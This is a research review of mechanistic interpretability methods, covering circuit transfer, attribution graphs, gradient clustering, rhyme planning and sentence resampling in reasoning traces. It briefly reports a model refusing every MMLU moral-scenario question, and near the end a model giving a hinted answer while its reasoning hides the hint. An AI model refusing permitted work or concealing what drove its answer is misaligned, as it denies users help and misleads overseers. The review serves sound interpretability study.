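In GPT-2 small, the method split a mixture of indirect object prompts and repeated sequences into seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. It also did fairly well on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction. All of the indirect object prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of the seven pairs, the groups' circuits also clearly explained different variants.

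It was much less useful for the other 129 pairs, where its groups were not consistently better than random ones. For variants of a single task, the researchers had to set the number of groups to the number of variants, which would be unknown for ordinary text, because the automatic choice produced too many. Rai and colleagues treat each group as a hypothesis about a mechanism that still needs testing, and they leave open how to describe a group in words or assign a new prompt to one.

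### Many circuits, one mechanism

Makou and colleagues argue that researchers can also make the opposite mistake of seeing several mechanisms where there is only one. They kept the task and prompt structure fixed and varied only how common the words are in the model's training text. Each prompt shows five random words and a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth. They used four frequency bands and a control group with words sampled by their natural frequency. For each of the five conditions, they ran the search three times on fresh prompts in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

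The circuits for different bands looked different, and those for rare words were larger in every model except the smallest. But repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits from the same band and 0.366 between two from different bands. Only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches for a band. A researcher who ran one search per band could easily mistake variation between searches for specialisation.

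They then tested whether the connections specific to one band help that band more than the others. They took the connections common to all five conditions, added those specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band itself. Keeping the connections that occur in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost by keeping only those common to all five, except in the smallest model, which does poorly on the task.

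In another test, which did not use the circuits, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at the last position with the state from a different prompt. In all but the smallest model, the output then matched the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether that prompt came from the same frequency band. Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference between the circuits "phantom specialization".

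To check that their procedure could detect a difference, the researchers also built a case with a known one. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct knockouts confirmed that copying and answering from memory use different components, and the procedure detected the difference. The main result also held in a smaller study of subject-verb agreement.

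Their work also shows how a lenient test can hide missing connections. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if any of its connections is in the circuit. When the researchers tested the connections common to all five conditions this way, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only those connections, so much of the apparent success came from connections that the search had not selected.

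### Do the findings conflict?

The studies vary different things and apply different tests, as the table shows.

| Study | What changes between prompts | What the researchers compare | Do circuits work on each other's prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | How often the right name occurs | Scores and heads | The published circuit scores too high |
| Franco and colleagues | Name order and wording | Components, connections and signals | Not tested |
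| Wu and colleagues | Sentence template | Importance rankings and overlap | One example, where the effect reversed |
| Rai and colleagues | Difficulty, structure and vocabulary | Faithfulness and overlap | Both ways in 43 of 136 pairs |
| Makou and colleagues | How common the words are | Accuracy, overlap and internal states | Mostly, with losses from common to rare words |

The main results do not contradict each other. Makou and colleagues found one mechanism, but they changed only the frequency of the words, so the mechanism may still change with name order or sentence structure. Their prompts are lists of random words, with no grammar to rephrase. They also did not look for differences between token positions or between signals inside a component, which is where Franco and colleagues found the clearest groups.

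Their criticism does limit how much one can infer from differences in circuit structure alone. Wu and colleagues rely mainly on rankings and overlap, and Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuits for one group work on another. The prompts do fall into systematic groups, which random variation between searches would not produce. But circuits can differ systematically in structure and still perform the same computation, as the frequency bands showed.

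The transfer tests by Rai and colleagues meet this objection better, because they measure what the circuits can do. Overlap was also a poor guide to transfer in their data. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58.

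Their allowance for noise covers the choice of test prompts but not the variation from repeating the search. This may matter little, because Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches on the same frequency band gave circuits that performed almost equally well on each other's prompts, but they used a different task and search method. Limiting each circuit to 5% of the connections could also make it drop parts that its own variant barely needs but another variant needs more, even if both rely on broadly the same mechanism. Large failures in both directions, such as those between names and letters in GPT-2 small, are good evidence of a real difference in computation, while small or one-way failures are weaker evidence.

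### What a template-based circuit explains

A circuit found on a set of templates supports only the claim that, on similar prompts, its components and connections are enough to reproduce most of the model's average preference for one answer over another. The evidence for extending this claim to other wordings differs between parts of the explanation.

The heads are the part of a circuit most likely to carry over to new wording. GPT-2 small reused all of the original heads when the right name occurred more than once. The exact list of connections is less reliable, since another search on the same kind of prompt may return a different list that works equally well. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their study. The rule researchers use to summarise the circuit may be the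 least reliable part. "Cross out the repeated name" gives the right answer on every original indirect object sentence, but it gives no answer when both names occur twice, while the model usually still gives the right one.

To claim that a circuit explains how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects in general, researchers would have to test it on templates they did not use to find it. They would also need to search for circuits on those templates and test them on the original prompts, because transfer often succeeded in only one direction.

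Wu and colleagues suggest another way to match the claim to the evidence: define a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. A circuit's name would then cover no more than the circuit explains. But this definition helps predict the model's behaviour on a new sentence only if researchers can tell which circuit the sentence will engage, and Wu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do this yet.

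## What is found when behaviours are not picked by hand?

Testing a circuit on new wordings still leaves the researcher to choose the behaviour. Researchers can avoid that choice in three ways. They can explain a model's output on one prompt at a time, which requires no task; let an algorithm sort a model's predictions on ordinary text into behaviours; or study what one component does on all text. Each approach has revealed things that the classic studies missed, but each works only on some predictions or components, which introduces a different kind of selection.

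### Tracing one output at a time

Researchers can draw an attribution graph, like the one for the prompt about Dallas, without a template, a partner prompt or a wrong answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one.

1. They train a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers. It uses millions of features, of which only a hundred or so are active at any one token.
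2. They run the model on the prompt and record the active features. Where the features fail to reproduce what the MLP layers did, they add the missing part as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also hold the attention weights fixed at their values from this run.
3. They calculate how much each prompt token, feature and error node adds to every later feature and to the output. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
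4. They delete the nodes that hardly influence the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

A person then labels the remaining features by reading text that activates them, and groups similar ones. They test the resulting explanation by suppressing features in the real model. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", an 18-layer research model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph has two main routes to this answer. The words "plays" and "sport" activate features that raise the logits of sports in general, and the name activates features that raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

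Lindsey and colleagues, studying Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimate that these graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to quantify. They call their published cases "a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools, and present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not that they are common. Even in the successful cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

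The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so the one-quarter figure is not a success rate for ordinary text. They tried prompts they hoped would show something interesting, but some of these were hard, such as jailbreaks and medical diagnoses. The rate on random text could therefore be higher or lower.

Their most general finding is that several mechanisms, rather than a single rule, work side by side on almost every prompt they investigated. The same pattern appears when researchers apply attribution graphs to an old task. In a multi-organisation review of work with attribution graphs, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe what Goodfire found when it traced how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some features made larger numbers more likely, but were active only when the start year ended in a number close to 11. Others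 made larger numbers more likely whatever the start year was. One favoured even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. Together, these features look more like a collection of rough heuristics than a comparison of numbers. However, the reviewers think the features are probably narrow because their training rewards having few active at a time.

A graph also explains less than a circuit for a whole task would. The reviewers describe graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Researchers who want the general method must compare many graphs and decide which prompts belong together.

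### Where the graphs fail

Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". A model can continue with "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it, but the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows only that the answer "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model copied the letter of the right option, but not how it identified that option.

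The indirect object circuit would pose the same problem, because its 26 attention heads work mainly by selecting which name to attend to. Activation patching handles such cases well. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on cases where attention is not central to the computation. Researchers who use attribution graphs therefore also favour behaviours that suit their method, though not the same ones as researchers who use patching.

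Error nodes exclude another group of prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware in scrambled spelling, but the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They suspect that the second network performs poorly on text so unlike its usual input. Safety researchers would particularly want to explain responses to this kind of input. The joint review reports that error nodes often block the tracing of important circuits in other work too.

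Graphs also show only active features, although a model may give an answer because a feature was suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and that familiar names suppress them. To find such features, the researchers had to go back to paired prompts, comparing prompts about a known and an unknown person.

The remaining constraint is time. According to Anthropic, understanding a graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Researchers therefore have to choose which prompts to study.

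### From chosen prompts to random text

Ameisen and colleagues developed their method on simple prompts they wrote themselves, but evaluated its graphs on 260 tokens from the non-book portion of the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The table shows examples of both.

| Origin | End of the prompt | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | "basketball" |
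| Written by the researchers | "7 14 21 28 35" | "42" |
| Written by the researchers | "carrot: orange strawberry:" | "red" |
| Random text | "the optical fiber 104 is optically" | "coupled" |
| Random text | "Goodbye." "Good" | "luck" |
| Random text | "to stay and work in her lab over the" | "summer" |

The researchers' own prompts each have one right answer, based on a rule or fact. For the random prompts, the next word is mostly a matter of likelihood. "Good" could continue with "luck", "night" or "riddance", and there is no natural wrong answer to subtract. Redwood's criteria for a good behaviour would have excluded all three.

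The 260 tokens are also a filtered sample, which the researchers describe as "random but nontrivial". They kept only tokens that the model predicts correctly, and dropped "boring" ones that it predicts with 80% confidence or more, such as the second half of a common word.

The researchers first tested the features on tokens selected in this way by replacing the MLP layers with them, without any correction. With the largest set of features, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as before the replacement in 50% of cases. Errors build up from layer to layer, which is why the graphs need error nodes.

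They then scored each graph by how much of it consists of error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that, traced all the way back, starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at an error node. If error nodes supply 10% of the input at every step, completeness is about 0.9 however many steps there are. But only 90% of the influence survives each step back, so over five steps the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

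Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. These scores appear beside a link to one example graph, for a prompt labelled "uspto-telephone", and seem to apply only to that graph. The averages over the random text are in a separate chart. On the "uspto-telephone" prompt, a version with separate features for every layer scored 0.78 for completeness and 0.37 for replacement. The two versions explain individual steps almost equally well, but separate features for every layer make the chains longer, so more of the influence ends in error nodes.

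Neither score measures whether a person can understand the graph. The researchers chose the prompts they explained in detail, with labelled features and follow-up experiments, and used the random tokens to compare versions of the method. If each graph took two hours to understand, all 260 would take 520 hours, about three months of full-time work. The evaluation also used the 18-layer model, while the estimate of a quarter is for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the figures cannot be combined into one success rate.

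### Circuits for single questions

*Query Circuits* also explains one prompt at a time, but it looks for the circuit inside the model itself, without a second network. Its circuits include the attention heads, which attribution graphs treat as fixed. The paper tests this method on indirect objects and arithmetic, and also on exam questions from MMLU and ARC, which were not written for circuit research.

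The usual methods for finding circuits worked badly on single prompts. On an astronomy set from MMLU, a standard search in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to keep about 100,000 connections, a quarter of the model, before its circuits did better than randomly chosen connections. In GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 connections for individual indirect object sentences recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while one circuit of that size for the whole dataset recovered about 65%. Averaging over many sentences lowers the scores of connections that score highly on a single sentence by chance.

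The standard faithfulness ratio also broke down. On one marketing question, the model's score was −0.04 on the original, −0.16 on the corrupted copy and 0.10 with only the circuit running. (The score is the probability of the right option minus the average of the other three.) The ratio gives a faithfulness of 2.15, which looks better than perfect although the circuit misses the model's score by more than the corruption changed it. The researchers replaced the ratio with a measure that treats overshooting and undershooting alike:

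deviation faithfulness = 1 − (gap between model and circuit ÷ gap between original and corrupted question)

If the result is negative, they set it to 0. In the example the gaps are 0.14 and 0.12, so the circuit scores 0.

A search for a circuit often failed on the original question but succeeded on a paraphrase, because the search on the original wording had missed connections that were there. Keeping the best result from several searches gave circuits that used 1.3% of the model's connections and recovered, on average, about 60% of its performance on an MMLU question.

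This is progress on realistic questions, but each question still comes with four options, a single-letter answer and a corrupted copy that lacks the key clue. Choosing the best of several circuits also biases the score upwards. Because circuits vary so much with wording, a circuit found on a paraphrase may match the model's answer without being the one the model used for the original wording.

### Letting the data define behaviours

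Studying a model on a single prompt does not require choosing a task, but it reveals little about what else the model does. Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to find a model's behaviours by grouping its predictions. They started from the hypothesis that a model learns many separate skills, roughly in order of how often they are useful, and that its steady improvement with size is the average of many sudden gains.

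If this is right, the error on a particular token should drop suddenly at the model size where the relevant skill appears. Michaud and colleagues tested this on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, using Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens the error fell at one size, but more often it fell at several. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on many. In their data, most tokens appear to be polygenic.

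They acknowledge two other explanations. A sudden drop could be chance, because they had only one training run for each size. A gradual improvement could also mean that what a model learns does not come in separate units.

To identify individual skills, they used gradients. The gradient of a prediction lists how much the error on that token would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. Two predictions that rely on the same weights should have similar gradients. The measure of similarity ignores the length of the lists and compares their direction:

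similarity = (gradient A · gradient B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

Suppose a model had three weights, and the gradients of three predictions were (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The first two have a similarity of 1 because they involve the same weights in the same proportions. Both have a similarity of 0 with the third. A clustering algorithm then groups predictions whose gradients are similar.

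The researchers applied this to 10,000 predictions by the smallest Pythia model and sorted them into 400 groups. Many groups had something recognisable in common. Most contained predictions of the same token, usually for the same reason. Some were more abstract, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers, where the predicted tokens differed. In a model trained on simple stories, one group consisted of "time" after "Once upon a", and another of commas after phrases such as "One day". A third involved choosing the right noun from those mentioned earlier, which resembles the indirect object task. Behaviours with one clear answer therefore do occur in ordinary text, even when nobody selects for them.

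However, the selection of predictions favoured this result. Michaud and colleagues kept only tokens to which the model gave a probability above about 90%, partly because they expected such predictions to be more often monogenic. They also left out tokens that the model could predict by continuing a phrase from earlier in the text. These were very common and the algorithm had trouble grouping them, yet repeated sequences are among the behaviours that circuit researchers understand best. The clustering also puts each prediction in a single group, which assumes that each depends on a single skill, an assumption the researchers consider unrealistic.

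Group sizes are also an unreliable guide to how often a model uses each skill. The researchers tested their method on a small network for which they had set the frequencies of 500 subtasks, and the group sizes followed a noticeably flatter distribution than the true frequencies. Clustering is therefore more useful for suggesting behaviours to study than for estimating how often they occur.

It also does not explain how the model produces any of them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) added this step by clustering predictions automatically and then searching for a circuit of interpretable features behind each group. This produced thousands of circuits for behaviours that nobody had named in advance. Rai and colleagues similarly grouped prompts by the connections each prompt uses, but for tasks they had chosen. With automatic circuits, nobody has to pick the behaviour,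 but each circuit still explains the choice of one next token, and someone still has to work out what a group has in common.

### Starting from a component

A component that looks important on one task may do something different on most text. The negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small are an example, because they lower the logit of the correct name, which makes no sense in a circuit for finding that name.

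In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads on ordinary text. They found that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. In the sentence about Mary and John, the earlier layers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the head lowers its logit. Across all text this is useful, because models otherwise copy too readily. Their account explains 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

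The study shows that a single task can hide a head's general function. Names play no special role in what this head does, and the harm it appears to cause on the indirect object task is a side effect of generally helpful behaviour. But the 76.9% figure concerns one head out of 144, and this head was already known from work on chosen tasks. It is also unusually suitable for this kind of study because it has one main role. Ameisen and colleagues note that large components such as heads generally play many unrelated roles, which is why they study features instead.

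Similar behaviour may exist in larger models. Lindsey and colleagues often saw late features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that become active just before a particular word and make that word less likely. One such feature lowers the probability of "Austin" when it is the likely next token. The researchers suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but do not know why the features are so common.

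Features have a different problem, which is that they can be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. In larger sets of features, each feature tended to cover fewer of the prompts.

They also tried to describe a feature's connections independently of any prompt. For a feature that makes the 18-layer model name a game, many of the strongest connections led to features with no clear relation to games. A model represents so many features in a limited space that unrelated ones end up connected, even if they never occur in the same text. The researchers therefore weighted each connection by how the two features behave on real text:

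weighted connection = raw connection × average activity of the earlier feature when the later one is active

(The average gives more weight to tokens where the later feature is more active.) A raw connection of 6 between features that are never active together becomes 0, while one of 0.5 becomes 2 if the earlier feature has an average activity of 4. With this correction, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. But it also removes real effects. If one feature always keeps another switched off, the two are never active together, so their connection disappears from the list.

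The researchers could fully check their feature descriptions only on a task they had picked by hand, two-digit addition, where they could record a feature's activity on all 10,000 possible problems. This exposed mistakes they had made when judging from text examples alone. They had thought one feature indicated that the sum ends in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be much less reliable for vaguer behaviours such as refusals. Explanations of behaviours that were not picked by hand therefore depend on labels that researchers can best verify on well-defined behaviours.

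### How many predictions are crisp?

These studies do not measure what share of a model's predictions is crisp. Michaud and colleagues come closest, observing that most tokens seem polygenic, but they based this on looking through many curves and gave no percentage. A token can also be monogenic without being crisp. For example, completing "Once upon a" may depend on a single skill, but that skill is recalling a memorised phrase, which involves no rule that carries over to other prompts.

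Confidence is not a good substitute, as the probabilities that models give to the right token show.

| Predictions | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|
| Random tokens for evaluating attribution graphs (Ameisen and colleagues) | Below 80% |
| Predictions for clustering in Pythia (Michaud and colleagues) | Above about 90% |
| Predictions for clustering in the model trained on stories (Michaud and colleagues) | Above 50% |
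| Indirect objects in GPT-2 small (Wang and colleagues) | 49% on average |
| Factual recall in GPT-2 XL (Meng and colleagues) | 27% on average |
| Tokens that contribute most to the total error of Pythia models (Michaud and colleagues) | Roughly 0.1% to 3% |

The filters used for attribution graphs and for clustering in Pythia keep ranges of model confidence that do not overlap, so the two studies describe different model behaviours. The indirect object task, the standard example of a crisp behaviour, would mostly fail the clustering filter because the model is not confident enough. Counting only confident predictions would therefore miss crisp behaviours like this one and include memorised phrases.

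One could measure this directly by sampling tokens at random and checking whether each has one right answer and whether a simple rule produces it. The first check is hard because many continuations may be acceptable, and the second because failing to find a rule does not show that none exists. The sample would also need to include the tokens in the table's last row. Predictions with almost no error are by far the most common in the Pythia models, but the total error comes mainly from tokens to which the models gave very low probability, and both filters exclude those tokens.

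## What changes when a behaviour takes many tokens?

Researchers who trace single prompts or cluster a model's predictions no longer choose the behaviour by hand, but they still explain one next token at a time. Some behaviours can't be captured by one token. Suppose a user asks a model to decline a dinner invitation politely. It might write "Thank you so much, but I can't make it", or "I'm afraid I have plans that evening, though I'd love to see you soon". Both replies decline politely, but they share almost no words. Their politeness comes from several small choices spread over each reply, so no single token's logit measures it.

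The content of a paragraph poses the same problem, because the model can order and word it in many ways. A plan is harder still, because it affects words before the point where a reader can recognise it. Researchers have therefore either reduced longer behaviours to something they can score at one position, or changed the unit they score.

### Asking for a letter

The simplest way to reduce a many-token behaviour to a single token is to ask a multiple-choice question. For example, researchers offer a model options A to D on a political issue and compare the probabilities of the four letters as the first token of its reply, instead of reading what it writes. This works only if the most probable letter matches the answer the model would give in writing.

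Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared a model's most probable first letter with the answer that a classifier extracted from its full reply. They gave six instruction-tuned models exam questions from MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues, asking each question ten times with the options in different orders. On the survey questions, the letter and the written answer disagreed in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B.

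Wang, Hu and colleagues' follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (2024), found a disagreement of 56.8% on MMLU for Google's Gemma 7B. The table combines the MMLU results from both studies.

| Model | Letter and written answer disagree | Accuracy by first letter | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
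| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The two methods' accuracies differ much less than their answers do. For Llama 2 7B, the methods disagree on half of the questions, but their accuracies are only 6 percentage points apart. A researcher who compared only accuracies would underestimate how often the methods disagree.

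One cause of the disagreements is that models start their replies in different ways. Gemma usually repeats the word "Answer:" before giving a letter, but reading the letter at the third token made the results only slightly more stable. Refusals are another cause. Llama 2 7B declined to answer every MMLU question on moral scenarios, but the first-letter method records a choice anyway. The prompt can also affect the first letter more than the written answer. When the instructions included a sample question that ended in "Answer: C", C was the most probable first letter for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

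Neither study looked for circuits, but the results matter for circuits that researchers find by scoring letters. If the model would write a different answer from the letter it scores highest, such a circuit explains an answer the model does not give. The prompts in the Chinchilla study ended in "Answer: (", which forces a letter to come next, so the study shows only how the model answers under that constraint. The models in the table date from 2023 and early 2024, and disagreement was lowest in those that follow instructions best, so it is probably lower in newer models. However, many newer models reason at length before they answer, so their first token is only the start of the reasoning.

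### Three letters in a row

Some outputs are short and regular enough to score token by token. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied how GPT-2 small continues "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" with "WVZ". As far as they knew, no earlier circuit study had explained a behaviour with several output tokens. They scored each letter separately, as the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the other capital letters.

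The tokenizer restricted the prompts even more than in the single-token studies. Each word had to split into its capital letter and a remainder, as "Cane" splits into "C" and "ane". Only 381 of 6,775 common nouns do. Each acronym had to split into three single-letter tokens, which excludes many familiar acronyms. After the researchers also dropped acronyms with Q, U or X, 1,154 of the 17,576 possible three-letter combinations remained.

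*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* identifies a circuit of eight attention heads in GPT-2 small that predicts three-letter acronyms. The circuit matches the full model's score when the other heads' outputs are replaced with averages. Four of the eight, the letter mover heads, attend to the capital letter of the relevant word and copy it, and these same four matter for all three letters. Changing the letters already in the acronym makes the model worse at predicting the next one, and has a larger effect than changing the earlier words. GPT-2 small therefore uses the letters it has already written to track its position in the acronym, which a single-token task could not have revealed.

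However, the researchers put the correct earlier letters into the prompt, so the model never had to continue from its own mistakes. In effect, they studied three single-token predictions side by side. They could do this because these acronyms, unlike a polite refusal, have a fixed length and one correct letter at each position.

### Working back from a rhyme

In a longer text, researchers can pick one decisive word and trace backwards from it. Lindsey and colleagues did this for a couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They drew an attribution graph for "rabbit", and it led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. They had expected the model to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

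When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model changed the whole line, for example to "His hunger was a powerful habit". The same features had also contributed to the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

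*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or a second network that supplies the features may not have had one for the planned word. The model may therefore plan more often than the method detected.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method called steering. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for example, they took the model's average internal state at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then added 1.5 times this difference to the model's state at a single token, either the last word of the first line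 or the line break after it.

With this method, Maar and colleagues changed Gemma 2 9B's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the middle of a line prepares for its rhyme, they removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second line, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan ahead.

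Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a model holds its plan for a rhyme. They trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme word from the model's state at the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the classifiers did much better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. Ma and Rui then replaced the state at the line break with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of the new lines to the other rhyme, though that figure is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts (uncertainty interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, because these models use the last word of the first line throughout. The line break can therefore contain information about the rhyme that the model does not use from there.

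The studies also disagree about what counts as planning. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* requires one internal representation to cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" can cause a model to write "an" rather than "a" beforehand. On couplets, however, the paper reports that "even large models seldom plan far ahead", although models often identify a rhyme early.

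All these studies examine plans that end in a word at a predictable place. Maar and colleagues say they chose rhymes and question answering for this reason. A couplet also limits the acceptable endings to words that rhyme. A researcher studying how a model plans a letter of complaint would have no such word to start from.

### Scoring the whole passage

Another option is to score every token in the passage. The probability that a model writes a given text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with the earlier ones in place. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

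log-probability of a text = sum of log(probability of each token, given everything before it)

If a three-token reply has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the reply has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02. Researchers can subtract the log-probability of a different reply to get something like a logit difference. If they fix the text in advance, one run of the model gives the probability of every token in it, and the reply's log-probability changes smoothly, so patching and gradient methods still work.

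When a behaviour takes many tokens, the probability of a particular reply measures only one wording of it. A component that makes a model more polite could lower the probability of one polite sentence by making other polite sentences more likely. This probability also falls with length. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a five-token reply has a probability of about 3% and a ten-token reply about 0.1%, however good the replies are. Many tokens in a passage only complete a word or a grammatical phrase, and changes in their probabilities can hide a small change in the behaviour of interest.

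It is also unclear how well such scores match what models write. *My Answer is C* tested only first tokens, and Wang, Ma and colleagues call for the same test on the probabilities of whole answers. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) looks for the parts of an input that matter most for a summary or an answer. It compares several other ways to turn a text into a number and finds that they can lead to similar explanations, depending on the model.

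Explaining each output token separately and adding up the results can also mislead. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that the usual methods measure how much each output token depends directly on the prompt and ignore its dependence on earlier output. Suppose a prompt contains two facts, and the model writes an intermediate step before its answer. The step depends 90% on the first fact and 10% on the second. The answer depends 80% on the step and 20% directly on the second fact. If we count only direct influence, the first fact contributes nothing to the answer. If we trace the step's influence back to the prompt, the first fact contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% and the second 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%.

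Walker and Ewetz build a graph of these dependencies, with tokens or sentences as nodes instead of internal features. Across several models and datasets, this improved existing methods by up to 40% on average. To make the shares of influence add up to 100%, they set negative influences to zero, so the graph leaves out anything that made an output less likely. They present the graph as a way to follow influence through a text, not as an account of the model's internal computation. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* reports similar problems with long reasoning, where existing tools are slow and attribute too much influence to the model's own intermediate text. Its method scores a whole span of output at once, cutting computing time from hours to seconds.

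### Resampling sentences

Researchers who study long reasoning have moved further from the circuit approach by treating whole sentences as the parts to explain. In a post about this work, Bogdan and Macar favour sentences because a text has 10 to 30 times fewer of them than tokens, and because a sentence often makes a single point.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of each sentence in solutions written by DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard mathematics problems. These 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

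1. Keep the text up to and including the sentence, let the model finish it 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Cut the text just before the sentence and let the model finish it 100 times from there.
3. From the second set, keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of a different meaning.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers, using the KL divergence.

Sentences that set out a plan or express doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", mattered more on average than sentences that recall facts or carry out calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal digits and got 20, but this count includes a leading zero, so the right answer is 19. The model's chance of finishing correctly fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply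 at sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. This method ranked sentences that carry out calculations as most important and did not detect the turning point at sentence 13. A plan may not help the model answer immediately, even if it determines which calculations the model does next.

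The researchers also used two methods based on the model's attention. One finds attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, and the other blocks attention to a sentence and measures how later sentences change. Their results correlated weakly with those from resampling, at 0.22 and 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because the methods measure partly different things. The correlation is still too weak for one method to replace another when judging an individual sentence.

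Resampling has its own selection bias. If a model always gives the same answer, no sentence can change the distribution of answers, so the researchers chose problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time, while circuit researchers prefer prompts on which the model nearly always succeeds. The two kinds of study therefore describe models in different situations as well as at different scales.

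### Influence without a turning point

In *Thought Anchors*, a few sentences have a large effect. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Thought Branches* when they gave the same model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one response in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, and had the model finish each version 100 times.

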